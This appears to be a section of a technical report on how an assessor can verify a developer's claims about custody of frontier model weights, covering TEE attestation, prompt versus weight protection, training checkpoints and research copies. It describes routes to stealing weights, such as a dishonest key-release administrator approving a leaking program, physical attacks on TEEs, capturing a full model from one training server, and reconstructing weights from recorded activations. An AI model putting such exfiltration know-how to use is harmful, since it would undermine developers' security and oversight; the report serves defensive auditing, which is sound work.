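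Hashes are more useful for checking that a developer serves the right model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, discusses a developer who secretly trains an approved model further on other data. The trust would give the hash of the approved weights to the company that rents out the servers, which would compare it with the hash of the weights the developer uploads. According to the proposal, this fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware. The check would also miss a copy on rented servers that the developer never submitted for checking.

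An audit of the code in the TEE covers only that program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the program use the decrypted weights only as inference requires and, in particular, not send them out through its communication channel. If the assessor has read the code and confirmed that the measurement matches it, then the program does not leak the weights, barring bugs that the audit missed. The audit doesn't cover the training cluster that produced the weights, the machine that encrypted them or any checkpoint that a researcher copied earlier. It also doesn't cover older versions of the program. If a retired version has a known flaw and the KMS still accepts its measurement, an attacker can start that version and use the flaw to reach the weights. The assessor should therefore ask for every measurement that the KMS accepts.

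### A system built to protect the owner

Confidential computing was designed for a different problem from judging a custody claim. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, three parties do not trust one another: the model's owner, the user whose data the model processes, and the service provider that runs the machines. The design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE. Confidential computing works well for keeping the owner's weights from the provider and the user, because the owner has a strong incentive to check the attestations carefully and withhold the key from any server that looks suspicious.

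A custody assessment examines the owner of the weights. The owner had the weights before they entered the TEE, and it usually writes the code, supplies the reference values and decides which measurements the KMS will accept. It may also own the machines. A developer who wants to keep an undeclared copy doesn't need to break into the TEE, because the TEE isn't designed to keep the weights from their owner. Imamura treats the developer as a possible adversary, but aims to catch false statements about the code rather than hidden copies of the data.

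The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers only inference, though it also warns about insecure backups. It explicitly leaves out training, fine-tuning on private data and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings), while noting that confidential computing is relevant to all three. A developer who cites this design to support a custody claim is applying it beyond its scope.

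Even the narrower guarantee depends on assumptions about the hardware. Duddu and He assume that the manufacturer is trustworthy, and they exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) likewise relies on the integrity of the manufacturer's keys and the absence of undisclosed firmware flaws. Someone who obtains a chip's secret key can sign a false attestation for any code without having the chip. Physical access makes this a practical concern. In 2025, researchers showed that inexpensive equipment attached to the connection between a processor and its memory could defeat the protections of widely used TEEs. An owner who runs its own data center has such access. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds a substantial though narrowing gap between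 the attestation that cloud companies sell and what would withstand a state with physical access to the machines. An assessor should therefore find out where the attested machines are and who can open them.

### What attestation does for a custody claim

Attestation is still useful to an assessor, first because it rules out some attackers. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor can read the weights from memory. Suppose 300 administrators at a cloud provider have this access. If the developer moves the model into properly configured TEEs, those administrators can no longer read the weights through the operating system, and neither can hackers who break into the host. The assessor can then concentrate on the much smaller group who can change the approved code or the rules for releasing the key.

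Attestation narrows the search for other copies. Once the assessor has audited the serving code and confirmed that every serving environment runs it, they have little reason to keep checking whether those environments write weights to their logs, and can spend the time on training clusters, research machines and backups. The assessor should exclude only the attested environments, and still needs to check other virtual machines on the same hardware and any ordinary disks attached to it.

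Attestations also create a record that a developer cannot easily rewrite. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the company publishes the hashes of its firmware, system image and model weights, and records the expected measurements in a public, append-only log. If a frontier developer kept a similar log and stated in March that it had served a model only with code *c*, an assessor could prove the statement false by finding a February attestation with a different measurement. If a leaked file later appeared with a hash from the log, the developer could hardly deny that the file was its model. A different hash would not show whether the file came from the developer's model, since it could be an altered copy.

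Such a record is more useful if the assessor, rather than the developer, chooses which servers to attest and when. The assessor can also ask the developer to log a hash of every file in its inventory on the date it signs the custody claim. If someone later finds a weight file that clearly existed on that date and its hash is not in the log, the developer cannot claim to have declared it.

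## Telling protection of user prompts from protection of model weights

An attestation identifies the program that runs in a TEE, but not whose secrets that program protects. Most services sold as "private AI" use TEEs to hide users' prompts (questions, files and other inputs) and the model's responses from the company that runs the service. The company can do this even if dozens of its staff hold unencrypted copies of the weights. If a developer offers such a service as evidence for a custody claim, the assessor first has to establish whether it protects prompts, weights or both.

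### Two aims with the same technology

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic treat protecting prompts and protecting weights as independent. A system may do either or both, and each needs its own design because the data take different routes. Users send prompts all day, while the model's owner supplies the weights when a server loads the model. Irregular recommends weight protection particularly for models with dangerous capabilities.

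| | Protecting prompts | Protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the protection | The user | The model's owner |
| Whom they distrust | The hosting company and the model's owner | The hosting company and the user |
| Who holds the key | The TEE, which gives users a public key to encrypt with | A KMS, which releases the key only to an approved TEE |
| Where decryption should happen | Inside the TEE | Inside the TEE |
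| Who needs to audit the code | The user, or someone the user trusts | The model's owner |

A service can run in an attested TEE and still expose every prompt if the user's encrypted connection ends at the hosting company's front-end server, which decrypts the prompt and passes it to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include this arrangement as an option for systems that protect only the weights. To protect prompts as well, the user's software has to encrypt them so that only the TEE can decrypt them.

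How well the weights are protected depends largely on where the KMS runs. If the developer uses the cloud provider's own KMS, the provider technically could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights. A thief who takes over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the rules. A KMS on the developer's own machine avoids both problems, but the developer then has to build and secure it. For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires the TEE itself to generate and store the key.

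Protecting prompts and protecting weights also call for different audits. If the model's owner and the hosting company share the source code only with each other, the owner can confirm that the program does not leak weights, but users have to take the companies' word that their prompts are protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest open-source code where users need to check for themselves.

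In neither case does the TEE protect the weights from the model's owner, whom users distrust only over their prompts.

### Services that protect prompts

Cohere, an AI company that sells mainly to businesses, documents its service in unusual detail. Model Vault, which the company announced in *Introducing Model Vault* (2026), runs models on infrastructure reserved for a single customer. An encrypted version adds TEEs. In its *Encrypted Vault Overview*, Cohere promises that neither its own staff nor the cloud operator can see prompts or responses in plaintext. A request goes through five steps:

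1. A small program on the customer's side checks the vault's attestation with the help of a verification service run by Intel. If the check fails, the program refuses to connect.
2. The program encrypts the prompt with a public key that the attestation covers. The TEE generated the matching private key when it started, and shares it only with other vault machines that have passed attestation.
3. Cohere's network forwards the encrypted prompt. It can read the routing information but not the content.
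4. The TEE decrypts the prompt and sends it over an encrypted link to an Nvidia GPU in confidential-computing mode, where the model runs.
5. The TEE encrypts the response and returns it with a certificate that the customer can check.

Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges remaining risks, including side-channel attacks, attacks by someone with deep physical access to the hardware, and observation of the timing and size of requests. Some of the firmware is closed source, so customers can confirm its version but cannot inspect its source code.

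These promises cover prompts and responses. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* mentions that weights also pass through GPU memory, but does not extend the promises to them. Its *Encryption & Key Management* page describes keys for memory and for customers' requests, but none for stored weights. While a vault is running, the weights share the TEE's protected memory with the prompts, so an administrator of the host machine cannot read them there either. Before that, as far as the documentation shows, the weights are an ordinary file, and anyone at Cohere with access to an unencrypted version can copy it. Cohere also has the original weights of the models it trained.

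Cohere's *Supported Models* lists many models in the vault whose weights anyone can download, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen. A customer may have good reasons to run Qwen in a TEE, such as protecting prompts, but the weights are already public. The models are also small. Each runs on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 such GPUs for its weights alone, so Cohere's service doesn't show that the same arrangement works for a frontier model.

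Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research paper on running language models in widely available TEEs, describes Apple's system as the state of the art. Apple's servers run the model in an attestable environment with a security model similar to iOS's. Relays run by other companies hide the user's IP address, which makes it harder to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

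Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the servers, yet promises that it cannot read users' requests. The promise doesn't limit what Apple can do with the weights, because Apple has them before they reach any server. The same is true of Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Google's models on Google's own accelerators. According to *OpenPcc*, outsiders also have difficulty verifying Google's privacy promises, because the code is closed and Google provides no compiled program to inspect. In both services, the operator can read its original copy of the weights, since the TEE protects only what is loaded into it.

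### Designs that protect weights

Weight protection matters most to a developer who wants to run a closed model on someone else's machines. A bank, for example, may want the model in its own data center so that its records stay there, but the developer doesn't want the bank to have a usable copy of the weights. Nvidia has published a reference design for this situation. Its *Trust & Threat Model* gives each party a role and specifies what that party should not be able to reach.

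| Party | What it controls | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the program image, rules for releasing the key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Customer | Which data may enter, who may use the service, how long data are kept | Unencrypted weights, model keys or model internals |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network and storage | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
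| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation and measurement tools | Model keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | The gateway, handling of prompts, user permissions | Model keys or unencrypted weights |
| Key-release authority | Reference values and the KMS | Administrator rights on the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Prompts and other inputs | Model internals or administrative control |

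The key-release authority sends the key only to a virtual machine whose attestation matches the model provider's rules, which keeps the weights from the customer and the platform operator.

Nvidia also lists what the design doesn't protect against:

- a malicious program image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the TEE
- an application that logs users' data
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system
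- side-channel attacks
- physical attacks
- a platform operator who switches the service off

The exclusion of physical attacks is a serious limitation here because the customer may own the building where the server stands. A bank's technicians, for example, can open the server, and the developer may never find out. Researchers have already defeated widely used TEEs with inexpensive equipment, so the developer should state in its custody claim whether it considers a copy on such a server protected, and against whom.

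A compromised key-release administrator could do more damage, and without visiting any site. The administrator could approve a program that writes the weights to an ordinary disk, creating a plaintext copy while every server continued to pass attestation. The assessor can look for signs of this in the key-release log. Suppose a developer has supplied a model to 12 customers with four servers each. The log should show the key going to 48 servers, all running approved programs, and the developer would have to explain any additional server.

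Nvidia describes nearly the same roles for models that run in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. In this version, the model provider also supplies the code that serves the model. The first exclusion therefore matters more to the customer, because that code handles the customer's prompts.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party with data at stake to be able to read the source code. Nvidia considers this usually unnecessary, because the parties can agree on signed files, measurements and permitted network connections, and add source review or an outside audit for sensitive uses. That may be enough for two companies with a contract, but not for an assessor, who needs to know what the approved program does with the weights as well as whether the customer is running it.

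Nvidia's document describes roles, not a live deployment. A developer who cites it to support a custody claim should therefore also supply the key-release log and lists of the sites where its model runs and the programs it has approved.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design that protects both model weights and user data. The TEE decrypts the weights after attestation in both directions, and only then accepts the user's private data, so the hosting company can read neither.

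### Who can read what

The next table compares the three designs, assuming that one company owns the model and another runs the servers, that the TEE works as intended, and that the prompt-only design stores its weights unencrypted.

| Party | Prompts protected | Weights protected | Both protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own prompts | Own prompts | Own prompts |
| Hosting company | Weights, from the stored file | Prompts, at its front-end server | Neither |
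| Model owner | Weights | Weights, and prompts if its code in the TEE secretly copies them | Weights |
| Thief who copies the server's disk | Weights | Only encrypted weights | Only encrypted weights |
| Dishonest key-release administrator | Weights, if able to reach the stored file | Weights, by approving a program that leaks them | Weights and possibly prompts, by the same method |

The model owner can read the weights in all three designs. If the owner also runs the servers, the first two companies in the table are the same company, and it keeps a readable copy even under the strongest design unless it has destroyed every plaintext version and given up control of the key. The combined design therefore supports a serving claim but not a custody claim.

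### What the leading developers offer now

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on May 22, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference. Google and Amazon rented out TEEs as infrastructure, but customers who called a model through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock could not have their requests run in one. Ansari concluded that the technology was ready but the companies had not built it into their products. He warned that none of the 20 oversight mechanisms in his survey was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

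The survey measured what customers could use and check. A developer could protect its weights with TEEs without telling customers, since users don't need to do anything differently. The lack of a product for customers is therefore weak evidence that a company leaves its weights unprotected. A published design is also weak evidence that a company protects them. *OpenPcc* notes that the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic gives a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy. An assessor should ask what runs on Anthropic's servers rather than infer it from the paper.

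Since May, OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches for misuse across a customer's related requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, August 19, 2026). The content stays on the customer's own systems or, in an option then under development, on OpenAI's systems under a key that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the kind of risk, except that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. The customer's key opens stored prompts and responses but gives the customer no control over the weights, although readers could easily take an announcement of "customer-controlled keys" to mean that it does.

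On November 25, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the service processes prompts and responses in attested environments that OpenAI's engineers cannot look into. It is in alpha, with no date for general availability, and OpenAI is still adding the computing capacity it needs for a wider release. Ansari's finding about OpenAI is therefore out of date for this group but still accurate for most customers.

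Anthropic has taken a different approach. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes safeguards for businesses that Anthropic announced in September. Customers' data stay in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated monitoring sends alerts directly to the customer without review by Anthropic's staff. These safeguards control where data are stored and who reads them afterward. As described, they don't involve running the model in a TEE and don't concern the weights.

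### Questions for any announcement

Seven questions are usually enough to place an announcement. The answers here are for OpenAI's Private Inference, based on Faisal's report.

| Question | Private Inference |
|---|---|
| Which data does the promise cover? | Prompts and responses |
| Who should be unable to read them? | Everyone at OpenAI, including its engineers |
| Does the company that runs the service also own the model? | Yes |
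| Where does the service process the protected data? | In attested confidential environments |
| Who can obtain the key to the stored weights? | No information |
| Who can check the code? | OpenAI says that others can verify the system's security, but the report does not explain how |
| How many of the model's servers does it cover? | Only those for a small test group |

The first three answers show that Private Inference is a service that protects prompts, so its launch gives an assessor almost no reason to change their estimate of how well OpenAI controls its weights. It could still become useful evidence if OpenAI answered the question about the key. If the weights on those servers come from an encrypted file, and the KMS releases the key only to the attested program, then OpenAI has a combined design there and can prove it by showing the assessor the rules and logs.

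The assessor should then ask whether the same model also runs on ordinary servers. Suppose a developer runs it on 10,000 servers, 200 with TEEs and 9,800 without. An administrator who wants the weights can take them from any of the 9,800, where they are readable in memory. The 200 servers with TEEs protect the prompts of the customers who use them, but they don't make the weights any harder to steal.

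## Finding the copies in training clusters and checkpoints

Even a developer that served every model from TEEs would have to account for copies made before deployment, starting with those made in training. Attestations from inference servers don't cover these copies. During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and the run regularly saves them to files so that a failure doesn't destroy the work.

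### Where the weights are during a run

A trillion-parameter model is far too large for a single GPU. Developers have to divide it across hundreds, according to *MOLT* (2026), a paper on a framework for training AI agents. Training also needs more memory than inference because the optimizer (the part of the training program that calculates how to change each weight) stores several extra numbers per weight. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that the widely used Adam optimizer takes up six times as much memory as the weights.

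Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work:

- Tensor parallelism splits each table of weights, so that every accelerator computes a slice of every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different accelerators.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It places different "experts" on different accelerators.
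- Data parallelism has several groups of accelerators train the same weights on different text and combines their results after each step.

The first three divide one copy into pieces. Data parallelism multiplies the copy, unless the developer also spreads the stored weights across the groups.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, is a well-documented example. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it for much of the run in this arrangement:

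8 (tensor) × 16 (pipeline) × 128 (data) = 16,384 GPUs

Each server had eight GPUs, so it worked on only a sixteenth of the model, or about 51 of 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, which was not enough to run the model. But the cluster of 2,048 servers held 128 copies of each sixteenth, and someone who controlled 16 servers that held different sixteenths could have collected a full copy.

Under a different layout, one server can be enough to capture a full copy. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of an openly published model with 375 billion parameters. Each GPU permanently stores only a small share of the weights. Just before it computes a layer, it fetches the missing parts of its slice of that layer from other machines over the cluster network. Together, the eight GPUs in a server therefore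 work through the entire model in every training step. An intruder with full control of that server could save each layer as it arrived and have all 758 gigabytes of weights after one step. They would fit in the server's main memory, which holds about 1.6 terabytes.

A developer may truthfully tell an assessor that no machine in its cluster stores the whole model. The assessor should then ask whether the whole model passes through any one machine, and whether the cluster encrypts that traffic.

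Copies can also be in different data centers. Google trained Gemini 2.5 with data parallelism across several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers, as *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports. Each data-parallel group normally works on the complete weights, so each site probably had at least one full copy.

Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, adds more machines. The model generates answers, a second program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), written for practitioners, describes separate clusters for generating, scoring and training. It classes the first two as "stateless" because a failed machine there only has to reload the weights, which takes less than a minute. An engineer worried about lost work can therefore ignore those clusters, but an assessor can't, because the generating machines run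 the current model and need standing permission to fetch new versions of it. The scoring machines load weights too, though they may be those of another model. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialized versions of its largest model from the same checkpoint and then merged them, so this phase alone produced six full-size models.

### Why runs save their weights so often

The accelerators in a training run work in lockstep, so one faulty chip can stop all of them. Several developers have published how often this happens. The smallest run in the table produced Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model trained in late 2025. The company Lablup analyzed that run in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

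| Run | GPUs | Period | Interruptions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (published 2024) | Up to 16,384 | 54 days | 466, of which 419 unexpected | 2.8 hours |
| ByteDance, model with over 70 billion parameters (2025) | 9,600 | About three months | 175 | About 12 hours |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model with over 200 billion (2025) | 9,600 | About one month | 125 | About 6 hours |
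| Solar Open (2026) | 480 | 1,294 hours of training | 23 | 56 hours |

The counts are not strictly comparable, since ByteDance's include restarts to change the code and Lablup's cover only abnormal terminations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb of one failure every four to eight hours on 512 GPUs, several times as often as Lablup measured on a cluster of nearly the same size. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) expect hardware failures daily and sometimes hourly at the newest facilities, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, their draft for the US standards agency NIST. An assessor who wants to know how many checkpoints a run should have produced therefore needs the developer's own logs.

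After a failure, the run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats everything since. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, calculates that with a save every 30 minutes, each failure in the Llama 3 run would have cost 4,096 GPU-hours on average. Over 419 failures, that comes to as much as $15 million at cloud prices. More frequent saves reduce this loss but take time themselves. A standard formula gives the best compromise:

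best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

For Solar Open, Lablup put the time per save at 18 seconds and the time between failures at 56.2 hours, which gives a best interval between saves of about 45 minutes, but the team saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes in the main phase. With the same save time and an unexpected failure every 3.1 hours, as in the Llama 3 run, the formula gives about 11 minutes. Larger clusters and faster saving both shorten the best interval, so developers have good reason to make more copies as their clusters grow.

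For the first Gemini models, Google kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory and recovered from an intact one, according to *Gemini* (2023). For Gemini 2.5, training continued on the remaining chips when a group of them failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that this run spent 93% of its time on productive work, but it still lists saving and restoring checkpoints among the ways to recover from failures. Recovering from memory makes a run less dependent on files but requires extra copies in memory.

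### From accelerator memory to long-term storage

The details vary between developers, but a save can go through six steps:

1. Each accelerator copies its share of the weights and optimizer state into its server's main memory. In the Solar Open run, the servers reserved this space at the start and reused it for every save.
2. Training continues while a background process writes the data out. Engineers call this asynchronous saving.
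3. Some systems also send each share to the memory of another server. ByteDance's does so after every training step.
4. All servers write their shares to a storage system that the whole cluster can read. Each Solar Open checkpoint took up 1,295 gigabytes there.
5. A scheduled job copies finished checkpoints to separate long-term storage. The K2-Horizon team used Amazon S3, a commercial cloud service.
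6. A retention rule deletes older checkpoints but spares some as milestones.

Step 4 matters most for custody because the checkpoint puts weights that training spreads over many machines back together in one place. A thief then needs only one account that can read the checkpoint folder, rather than access to 16 of Meta's servers.

| Copy | How long it lasts | What a thief has to reach |
|---|---|---|
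| In accelerator memory | As long as the run is active | One server or many, depending on the layout |
| In the server's own main memory | Until the next save overwrites it | Every server that saves a different share |
| In another server's memory | Until a newer backup replaces it | Servers that together hold every share |
| On shared storage | Until the retention rule deletes it | One account with read access |
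| In long-term storage | Months or years | One account with read access |
| On an inference server in a TEE | Until the server shuts down | The approved code or the rules for releasing the key |

Designs that save only changes make the copies harder to count. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small "differential" checkpoints in the memory of the same and neighboring servers and moves full ones to remote storage in the background. A differential checkpoint is useless alone, but combined with the full checkpoint it builds on, it gives a more recent version of the model than any single file. An assessor who lists only full-size files will therefore date the newest copy too early.

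Machines also leave the cluster during a run. When ByteDance's system cannot tell which machine caused a fault, it removes a whole group, for example eight machines when only one or two are defective, and tests them while training continues elsewhere. Wan and colleagues keep checkpoints on solid-state drives as well as in memory, so a removed machine may still have shares of the weights on its drive. They store each backup outside the machine's own group so that a removal never destroys both copies of a share.

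*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving checkpoints first to a fast local drive in each server and then copying them to shared storage. Plaintext weights on such a drive conflict with the EU Code of Practice's rule on temporary storage, so a signatory who follows this advice has to encrypt the checkpoints there or justify another safeguard.

### How many checkpoints one run leaves

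Consider an illustrative model with one trillion parameters. A full checkpoint stores about 14 bytes for each:

2 (16-bit weight) + 4 (32-bit version of the weight) + 8 (two running averages kept by Adam) = 14 bytes

One checkpoint is then 14 terabytes. Real checkpoints are close to this size relative to their parameter counts, and Solar Open's work out to 12.7 bytes per parameter. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), which covers training on the Aurora supercomputer, reports that a full checkpoint is eight times as large as the weights alone, or 16 bytes per parameter if the weights take up 2.

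Suppose the developer saves every hour for 90 days and keeps one checkpoint a day.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints written | 24 × 90 | 2,160 |
| Data written | 2,160 × 14 terabytes | About 30 petabytes |
| Checkpoints kept | 1 × 90 | 90 |
| Storage for those | 90 × 14 terabytes | About 1.3 petabytes |
| Copies if two other sites also store them | 90 × 3 | 270 |

The assumptions are realistic. The training run for K2-Horizon's largest model saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually kept one per 5,000. Over 450,000 steps of pre-training (the first and longest phase), that comes to about 1,800 checkpoints written and 90 kept, not counting any rewritten after the run went back to an earlier point. Storage limits don't force developers to delete much, either. Meta had 240 petabytes of storage for Llama 3's pre-training, and 1.3 petabytes would have filled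 about half a percent of it.

Now suppose the same developer serves the finished model from 500 attested groups of servers. All 500 copies are the same version, with one root hash, loaded from one encrypted file. Each of the 90 checkpoints is a different version with its own hash, and none has to match the hash in the attestation. All 500 attestations could therefore be valid even if the checkpoints were stored unencrypted in a folder that half the research staff could read.

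The retention rule may not give the exact number of copies either. The K2-Horizon team started the next phase from an average of four late checkpoints, saved at steps 235,500, 237,000, 238,500 and 240,000. Only the last is a multiple of 5,000, so the team must have kept the other three outside the usual rule, at least until it had averaged them. Averaging also created a new copy that no training step had produced.

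Abandoned training attempts also make copies harder to count. The K2-Horizon run became unstable, stopped near step 84,550 and restarted from about step 82,000. The second attempt then passed the same save points with different weights. Unless the new files replaced the old ones, an inventory that identifies checkpoints only by step number would count two copies as one.

### What an intermediate checkpoint is worth to a thief

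A thief needs only the 16-bit weights, which take up 2 of the checkpoint's 14 terabytes. The optimizer state is useful only for further training, and isn't essential even for that. The K2-Horizon team discarded it partway through pre-training and continued from the weights alone, and the Aurora team describes restarting a run in the same way. An assessor who judges the risk of theft by the size of a full checkpoint will therefore overestimate sevenfold how much data a thief must copy, or by more if the thief compresses the weights.

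A stolen model's quality depends on when the training run saved it. K2-Horizon's report gives scores after each of the four stages of mid-training, a phase between pre-training and the final adjustments.

| Test | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 81.3 | 89.2 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
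| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 70.7 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 85.8 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 93.8 |

The model had essentially all of its general knowledge after stage 1, but it improved considerably in science and mathematics afterward. A thief with the stage 1 checkpoint would have had a clearly weaker model that already did well on difficult tests.

A thief with computing power could also finish training a stolen checkpoint. Pre-training used 15.1 trillion tokens, mid-training about 1.9 trillion and the final round of supervised training 0.33 trillion. A thief who stole the last pre-training checkpoint would have avoided about 87% of those tokens, and the developer's work after mid-training took only 13.3 days. The thief would also need suitable data and skilled staff, which a state or a rival company is more likely to have than a criminal group. For such a thief, late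 checkpoints are nearly as useful as the final model, and they are available months before its release.

Checkpoints from the first weeks of training are worth much less, but it is hard to measure when checkpoints become dangerous. During the training of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model, the score on one knowledge test fell by about 28 percentage points at a single checkpoint and recovered by the next one tested. If the assessor and developer agree to count only checkpoints above a certain capability, they should count the first one that crosses the threshold and every later one, so that a temporary dip doesn't take a valuable copy off the list.

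### The gap in common security standards

Companies often answer security questions with certificates, such as ISO 27001, or with a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes their controls. An assessor may learn little about checkpoints from these. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's gap analysis from February, compared those two and other widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-53, with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It describes checkpoints as both the means of recovering a long training run and "a portable copy of the model", and finds that existing standards do not adequately cover their integrity or access to them. The standards also do not define weights and checkpoints as critical data.

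According to the analysis, the standards are effective for the ordinary data centers they were written for. It recommends building on them and treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system with strong access controls. In the meantime, a certificate could still be useful if the company chose to include its checkpoint storage in the audit. The assessor should ask for the scope of the audit and check whether it names that storage.

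Monitoring is another weak point. Much of a training cluster's traffic stays inside the cluster, where, according to the foundation, there are fewer places to inspect data and the volume may overwhelm normal tools. Solar Open's servers, for example, wrote 1.3 terabytes in well under a minute every couple of hours, so another transfer of that size between two machines in the cluster would be hard to notice.

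NIST's draft, published for comment in July 2026, may eventually close part of the gap. Guo and Tomlinson list model theft as a major threat and call for developers to classify the protection needs of intermediate data as well as finished models. Their analysis is meant to prepare for later guidelines, so an assessor cannot yet hold a company to it.

### Records to request

The assessor should start by listing every storage path to which a run could write weights. The training program's configuration files usually name the main ones, and the upload job's settings name the long-term storage. The list should also include paths for local drives and for backups in other servers' memory. The assessor can then compare the list with the inventory.

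The developer should next give its retention rules, the dates they changed, and any exceptions. Keeping the last three checkpoints, the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, leaves a very different archive from keeping one in twenty, K2-Horizon's usual practice. Engineers also keep checkpoints for debugging, as Meta did, so the developer should say who may exempt a file from deletion and for how long.

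The third request is for a list of every person and program with read access. Much of this access belongs to service accounts, which are logins for programs. The training job needs one to restart, the upload job needs one to copy files, and the evaluation jobs need them to test milestones. An intruder who takes over any of these accounts can read complete checkpoints without breaking into the training machines. Five organizations shared the monitoring of the Solar Open cluster. In such a case, the assessor should find out which of them could also read the storage.

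Access logs show who used these permissions, but a full read of a checkpoint isn't suspicious in itself. The K2-Horizon run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times during one unstable stretch. The assessor should match each full read to a restart, an upload or a test, and ask about any that don't match.

Finally, the developer should provide deletion records, which the assessor can check against the storage system:

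expected growth = data written − data deleted

In the Solar Open run, 523 checkpoints of 1,295 gigabytes would total about 677 terabytes, but storage use grew by only about 510 terabytes. If checkpoints were the only files that changed, the team deleted about 167 terabytes, or 129 checkpoints. If a developer with the same figures produced records of 300 deletions, storage should have grown by only 289 terabytes, and the developer would have to explain the other 221. Training data and other files are also added and deleted, so a small mismatch means little. Even if the figures match, someone may have copied a checkpoint to another system before deleting it, and a deleted file's data may survive on the drive.

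## Finding the copies used for research, evaluation, fine-tuning and debugging

Checkpoints also leave the training archive so that researchers can study them, evaluators can test them, and engineers can fine-tune them. When a server starts producing nonsense, someone also has to inspect its memory. Each of these tasks usually puts the weights on another machine, often unencrypted and handled by code that changes every day. These copies are therefore harder to list than the checkpoints they came from.

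### Why this work resists enclosure

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND accepts only prespecified, audited and signed code in the TEE for a model that needs SL4 or above. Research code rarely meets this condition, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. If 50 researchers each change their code ten times a day, somebody has to approve 500 new measurements a day before the KMS releases the key for them. The company could instead approve one program that runs any code a researcher gives it. The attestation would still be valid, but it would no longer show what happens to the weights.

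Interpretability research needs the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. Activations are not weights, but enough of them can reveal the weights. For a simple layer *y* = *Wx*, a researcher can record the inputs and outputs for many tokens and arrange them as the columns of two tables, *X* and *Y*:

*Y* = *WX*, and therefore *W* = *YX*⁻¹

The second step works if there are as many tokens as *W* has columns and no input is a combination of the others. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, about 6,000 words of text could be enough. At 2 bytes per number, *X*, *Y* and *W* each take 134 megabytes. Rounding errors make the result inexact, so a thief would record more tokens and calculate a best fit. Recordings from only one point per layer are much harder to use, because several operations lie between them. But a folder of detailed activations from every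 layer could count as a copy that an inventory of checkpoint files would not include. The assessor should ask where in the model researchers record activations and how long they keep them.

Fine-tuning creates new versions of a model, and evaluation requires several of them. The EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) calls for evaluators to match the techniques available to people misusing the model, such as fine-tuning, and to test whether safeguards survive an attack. Suppose a developer tests five late checkpoints and keeps each in its normal form, a helpful-only form and three fine-tuned forms, one each for biology, cyberattacks and the removal of safeguards. That makes 25 models, or 50 terabytes at one trillion parameters and 2 bytes per parameter. If the developer can store the 20 altered versions as small corrections, it needs only five full copies, which makes the inventory much shorter.

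Debugging conflicts with a TEE most directly, because its standard tools work by exposing memory or recording what a program does.

| Tool | What it gives an engineer | Risk to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint | A pause at a chosen line, with a view of the program's memory | The memory may hold plaintext weights |
| Trace | A record of the program's steps | The record may include values from memory |
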